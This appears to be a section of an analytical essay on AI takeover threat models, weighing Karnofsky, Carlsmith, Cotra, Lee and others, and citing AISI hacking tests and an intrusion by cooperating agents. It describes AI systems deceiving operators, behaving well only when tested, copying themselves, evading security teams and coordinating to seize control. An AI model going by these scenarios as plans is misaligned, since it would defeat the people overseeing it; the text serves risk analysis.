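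So the evidence on coordination is mixed. Agents can already cooperate in large numbers, sometimes when people don't want them to. They have outproduced human institutions in parts of mathematics, but not in the broad range of work that a government or an army does. Because coordination improved so much between some models in Anthropic's experiment, the results from 2025 are a poor guide to what future models can do.

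### Turning ideas into money, machines and force

A large and well-coordinated AI workforce would still have to gain control of things in the physical world. Karnofsky expects it to start by making money, since copies with the skills of well-paid engineers, scientists and traders could earn a great deal, which would pay for more computers and more copies. Eventually this "virtual economy" could be as large as the human one. AIs could also operate robots or recruit people to help them, so he doesn't think their lack of bodies would protect us.

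At first, though, the earnings would belong to whoever owned the AIs, and competition would drive down the price of their work. Besides earning the money, the AIs would have to take control of it before their owners noticed.

Physical technology would also take time to develop, just as an airliner takes time to design and test. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises economic models in which technology can advance arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, much less. They still think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

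François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that most human intelligence lies in our civilization, in its language, books, tools and institutions, rather than in individual brains. Consistent with this view, Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive. If Chollet is right, even a brilliant AI could achieve only what its surroundings allowed, and civilization as a whole would remain the main source of progress.

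Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same year that differences in brains still matter enormously among creatures that share an environment. A chimpanzee raised in a human home is surrounded by books and tools but never becomes a scientist. An AI could also start from what civilization has already built, because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and companies give them access to software, laboratories and the internet.

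The reply is convincing about knowledge, which is easy to copy, but weaker about the parts of civilization that an AI can't download, such as factories, supply chains and people's willingness to follow orders. Chollet's point is therefore a good objection to the idea that a clever AI would quickly become powerful on its own, but it doesn't show that people would stay in control of a civilization in which AIs did most of the work.

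Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, argues in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022) that people came to dominate other animals by sharing knowledge and working together over many generations, not by outwitting them one on one. Beating every individual person therefore doesn't mean beating human society. Grace also points out that companies already exceed individuals in many ways and pursue goals that can conflict with everyone else's. She argues that if superhuman ability and the wrong goals were enough for disaster, companies should have caused one by now.

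Karnofsky's argument already addresses the first point, because it concerns a population of AIs rather than one. If people owe their success to large groups, we should worry about a larger group that shares knowledge faster. The comparison with companies is also imperfect, because companies consist of people who can resign, talk to journalists or refuse to break the law, and a company can't make a million copies of its best employee. A company made of AIs might have none of these limits.

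This answer succeeds only if the copies coordinate well. A company of AIs that lost information whenever one copy handed work to another would be less dangerous than its size suggests. It would also need customers, electricity and legal permission to operate, as human companies do. Grace's objection therefore defeats the argument that AI would outperform humanity simply because it outperforms every individual, but not the longer argument that adds evidence about copies and coordination.

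### Defenders who have AI of their own

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 6* describes his long debate with Yudkowsky on the subject and his later review of Bostrom's book, which repeated the criticism. A project normally gets most of its tools and ideas from outside, so the rest of the world improves along with it. In a simple model in the same notes, a project that gets most of its improvements from the world doesn't become its own main source of progress until it is as large as the world.

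One reply is that an AI project could grow far faster than any normal business because it can copy its workers, but its rivals can copy theirs too. Suppose a leading company's AI population grows 25-fold a year, and its rivals' populations grow equally fast but are six months behind. Each rival then has a fifth as many copies as the leader, so five rivals together have as many as the leader. The leader keeps its advantage only if it can grow faster than its rivals, sabotage them or act before they agree to work together.

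So far, the evidence favours Hanson. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored about the same on Epoch AI's general index in November 2026, and no company has come close to matching everyone else combined. A second reply to Hanson could apply even if no single project gets ahead. Karnofsky imagines AIs in many companies and countries all taking the same side, in which case it would matter little how evenly they were spread among those companies and countries.

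Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI should be compared with people who can use AI and other technology, not with unaided people, because human power has always come from tools and AI is one of them. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. The tie between bots and professionals at Metaculus is consistent with the forecasting prediction so far, but the bots have caught up so quickly that the prediction may not hold much longer.

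Defenders have also begun to use AI on a large scale. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and has drafted fixes for them. They also expect attackers and defenders to use far more AI as it gets cheaper, so neither side's advantage is certain to last.

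Karnofsky replies that the defenders' AIs might not defend them. He accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many stories about dangerous technology, but says it wouldn't help if AIs everywhere had goals that differed from ours and were willing to work together. In that case, he writes, "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

The disagreement therefore depends on whether AIs from different developers would take the same side. Suppose that five companies each run 200 million equally capable copies. If one company's AIs turn against people, they face every human institution and the other 800 million AIs, which are still helping people. If all five companies' AIs turn, people have no AIs left to help them. The AIs' abilities are the same in both cases, so we can't tell which case we are in by comparing those abilities with people's, however demanding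 the comparison.

AIs may well have some faults in common, because developers use similar methods and much of the same data, and so might all make the same mistake in training. But AIs with the same fault wouldn't necessarily work together. Five AIs that each wanted control for themselves would be rivals, and some might do better by helping people than by helping each other. The agents in the July intrusion all came from one company, so we can learn little from it about cooperation between models from different developers.

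Defenders also have to act in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the last century happening ten times as fast, but with people thinking and talking at their normal speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. AI advisers could help people decide faster, but a government that checked all their advice would lose much of the time it gained, and one that didn't would be relying on the AIs it was trying to defend itself against, or on others like them.

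Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough. He notes that in revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. An early, failed attempt could still give defenders time and motivation to improve their security. The July intrusion was a warning of this sort, and outside researchers investigated it. In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with greater hacking abilities.

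## Takeover claims that do not require outperforming humanity

General comparisons with people count many abilities that have little to do with power, so some arguments about takeover rely on a narrower test.

### Tasks that bring power

The best-known argument of this kind is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith says that an AI has "advanced capabilities" if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that "when performed at advanced levels grant significant power in today's world". His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. The AI can consist of many smaller systems, but it has to automate the tasks almost completely.

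An AI could meet this condition and be useless at everything else, and Carlsmith says it need not be human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. "Some set of tasks" could mean one task or all of them, and the definition doesn't specify how fast the AI must work or by how much it must outperform "the best humans". It also doesn't specify whether those humans are individuals or teams, although Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have been countries, companies and other groups.

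The definition also leaves out the AI's opponents. If every bank and ministry used AI to protect its networks, an AI that outperformed the best human hackers would gain far less power than it would have in 2021. Carlsmith accepts that the tasks that bring power can change.

He set the bar low deliberately. He wanted a condition that an AI would need to meet to be dangerous, and he admits that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening, even together. He doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The rest of the argument therefore has to come from other premises, all of them about the period up to 2070:

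1. It becomes feasible to build AI that has advanced capabilities, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power over people would allow it to do.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
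5. Their power-seeking adds up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Premise 5 replaces the bridging premise. It concerns the combined effect of many systems, so no single AI needs a decisive strategic advantage. But Carlsmith has to argue for it separately, because his definition of advanced capabilities doesn't imply it.

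His own estimates show how much depends on the later premises. In 2021 he gave premise 1 a probability of 65 per cent and the whole argument about 5 per cent. Those figures imply a 1 in 13 chance of catastrophe if such AI becomes feasible. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but kept the definition. If his estimate for premise 1 stayed the same, that chance rose to more than 2 in 13.

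### The people who would have to stop it

An AI that tried to take control would face different groups of people in turn, rather than all of humanity at once. At first, perhaps only a few dozen of its developer's employees could notice the attempt. If it copied itself to computers elsewhere, it would also have to get past other companies' security teams, and once it acted openly it would face governments and armies. At each point, the AI should be compared with the people who could notice and stop it. They may be tired, badly trained or not paying attention, so an AI worse than the best experts might still get past them.

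Deceiving its operators, the danger that *Levels of AGI* describes, would get an AI through only the first of these stages. Deception would help the AI more if it could stay hidden until nobody was strong enough to respond. But an AI that wants to run the world has to start giving orders at some point, and people will notice.

An AI trying to stay hidden would benefit from knowing when people were testing it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which sets out Carlsmith's premises beside its own, includes the precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well whenever its developers were checking, even if it was no better than they were at anything else.

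Hacking tests give some evidence about how AI fares against people's defences. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, a US security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest test so far, with no deliberately planted way in. The AI had to gain control of the part of the network that held the company's research. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

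| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but it might not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do as well about one time in 20. Still, progress has been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier test on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

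AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. The software lacked the most recent security updates, one of the usual protections was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

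For takeover, the most important condition is that the network had automatic protection but no security team or AI to investigate alarms. The models therefore beat defences that experts had prepared in advance, but didn't have to beat anyone who could respond to what they were doing. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which might have given an alert team time to notice it and disconnect the affected machines. The model might also have been stealthy enough to avoid detection, but we can't tell from this test. The test also ended once the model gained control, so the model never had to keep control after people found out.

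The results don't show that the models outperform the best human hackers either, since no people attempted the same test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in separate tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of easy challenges and 39 per cent of hard ones, but none of the "Elite" challenges. AISI says the results support giving both models OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which doesn't depend on a comparison with people. This is sensible, because a target's owner cares whether an attacker gets in, regardless of whether a person could have done it too.

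Many real targets are easier than Zero Energy. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. The article also quotes a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, but none exploited new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This suggests that careless defence currently matters more than attackers' skill. People could therefore make a takeover harder by paying closer attention to security, without making any AI less capable.

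### AI that can do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, proposes forecasting when there will be a completely self-sufficient AI population, which avoids comparing AI with people's abilities. She defines this population as a set of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, which together could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

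The AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. They would eventually need to invent new technology as materials ran short. Besides these abilities, they would need enough robots, which people or the AIs themselves must have put in place before the people die.

Cotra chose this milestone because of its connection with extinction, since an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply would soon shut down too. But she accepts that AIs might take over and stay in control while still depending on people for physical work. Self-sufficiency isn't enough for takeover either. A remote tribe that grows its own food and makes its own tools can survive without the rest of the world but has no power over it.

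In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones for any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** without people, the machines would still produce something, however little. In every major sector so far, removing all the people would cut output by 100 per cent.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow the sector down more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output, because they only get in the way.

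The next table illustrates them with invented numbers for a sector in which people and AIs together produce 100 units.

| Stage | People alone | AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 50 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 40 | 1 |
| Parity | 20 | 21 |
| Supremacy | 2 | 101 |

The two columns don't have to add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. A farm that relies on a tractor would produce very little without it and nothing without the farmer.

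Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything physical that goes into making and running AI. She thinks AI research is already very close to adequacy and expects it to reach it within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy could follow within a year, because millions of AI researchers would then be working on better AI. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills quickly, so progress in AI production would depend mainly on building enough robots and other machines.

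She forecasts that self-sufficiency might come within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, she gave a similar sequence. She expected AI to surpass the best experts at all remote work in the early 2030s and then, perhaps a year or two later, to control enough machinery to make more of itself.

Adequacy in AI production is roughly the point at which AI becomes self-sufficient. Supremacy in production, when AIs no longer benefit from human help anywhere in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing, would be far more dangerous. Cotra argues that such AIs would also do better without human help in almost any physical contest. By then, she expects every country to rely on a fully automated military, and she thinks AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. The argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on militaries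 being automated. A government could refuse to hand its weapons to AI even after its chip factories no longer needed people, though it would risk losing to a country that had handed over its own.

### Lee's objections

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. In their debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

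Lee bases part of his case on experience. Six years earlier, he had reported on a small delivery robot that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but it still hasn't. Self-driving taxis have also taken years to expand, even after the technology worked. Lee thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid robot to the hundred million or more that an AI population might need.

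He also doubts that good humanoid robots are close. Human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Cotra replied that robots are probably limited more by their brains than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If AI became good enough to use existing robots well, companies would have a reason to build many more.

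Both the number of robots and their durability matter. If factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double production every year, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, but will need about three more years to reach 100 million. If each robot lasts only a week and nobody can repair it, fewer than 100,000 will be working at any time in the tenth year. Even steady doubling is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that growth is easy to sustain from such low numbers, and that most buyers today want humanoid robots for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

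Lee's next objection concerns unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be profitable, and that more intelligent AI could work out much of the rest by trial and error. The profit argument is stronger for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable businesses that supply them.

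Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and pay people to do the remainder, since that would be cheaper than building a robot for every odd task. For example, someone would still have to be at a mine in Chile when a machine there got stuck. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually handle these tasks. She also suggests that highly intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee thinks developing such machines could take decades.

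Lee's doubts about a ten-year forecast for the robot route seem justified, because the forecast requires success in so many industries at once. But they are a weaker argument against takeover. Lee agrees that, a decade or more before robots can replace people, an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces. He hopes that people would refuse. Whether they could refuse depends on who controls the police and the food supply, and an AI doesn't need robots to control either.

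The number of people an AI needs could therefore be more informative than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. An AI would struggle to force that many people to keep working, and a strike by a small fraction of them could stop it. If it needed only a thousand, a few bribes and threats might be enough to keep them working. Cotra wants researchers to measure this number and track how it falls.

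### Superintelligence without takeover, and takeover without superintelligence

Given these arguments, superintelligence can be separated from the power to take over. The table below gives an imaginary system for each combination of the two. It counts a system as superintelligent if it reaches the top level of *Levels of AGI*, at which it outperforms every individual human at most cognitive tasks. "Feasible" means that the AI would succeed if it tried to take over.

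| | Takeover feasible | Takeover not feasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence** | Millions of fast copies run the chip plants, robot factories and armies of every major country. They work together well, and people have no other AI of similar ability. | One copy runs at human speed in a guarded data centre. Its owner can switch it off, and dozens of equally capable AIs elsewhere help people to watch it. |
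| **Not superintelligence** | Copies of a military AI operate nearly all the world's weapons and power grids. They are only as good as an average officer or engineer, but they can act together, and people have removed the manual controls. | A hacking AI can break into almost any company but can do little else. It closes banks and hospitals for a month, until people restore their systems and shut it down. |

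The military AI shows that superintelligence in this sense isn't necessary for takeover, and the AI in the guarded data centre shows that it isn't sufficient.

A more demanding definition doesn't necessarily change this. The guarded AI could meet DeepMind's definition by outperforming 20,000 experts who had the technology of 2010, and its owner might still be able to switch it off. It could even meet Bostrom's definition of strong superintelligence, by being vastly more capable than the whole of humanity was in 2014, and still lose to dozens of equally capable AIs that were helping people.

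But it could not have Bostrom's strategizing superpower, because its guards and the other AIs could still defeat it. The military AI might also lack that superpower, but wouldn't need it, because people had already given it their weapons.
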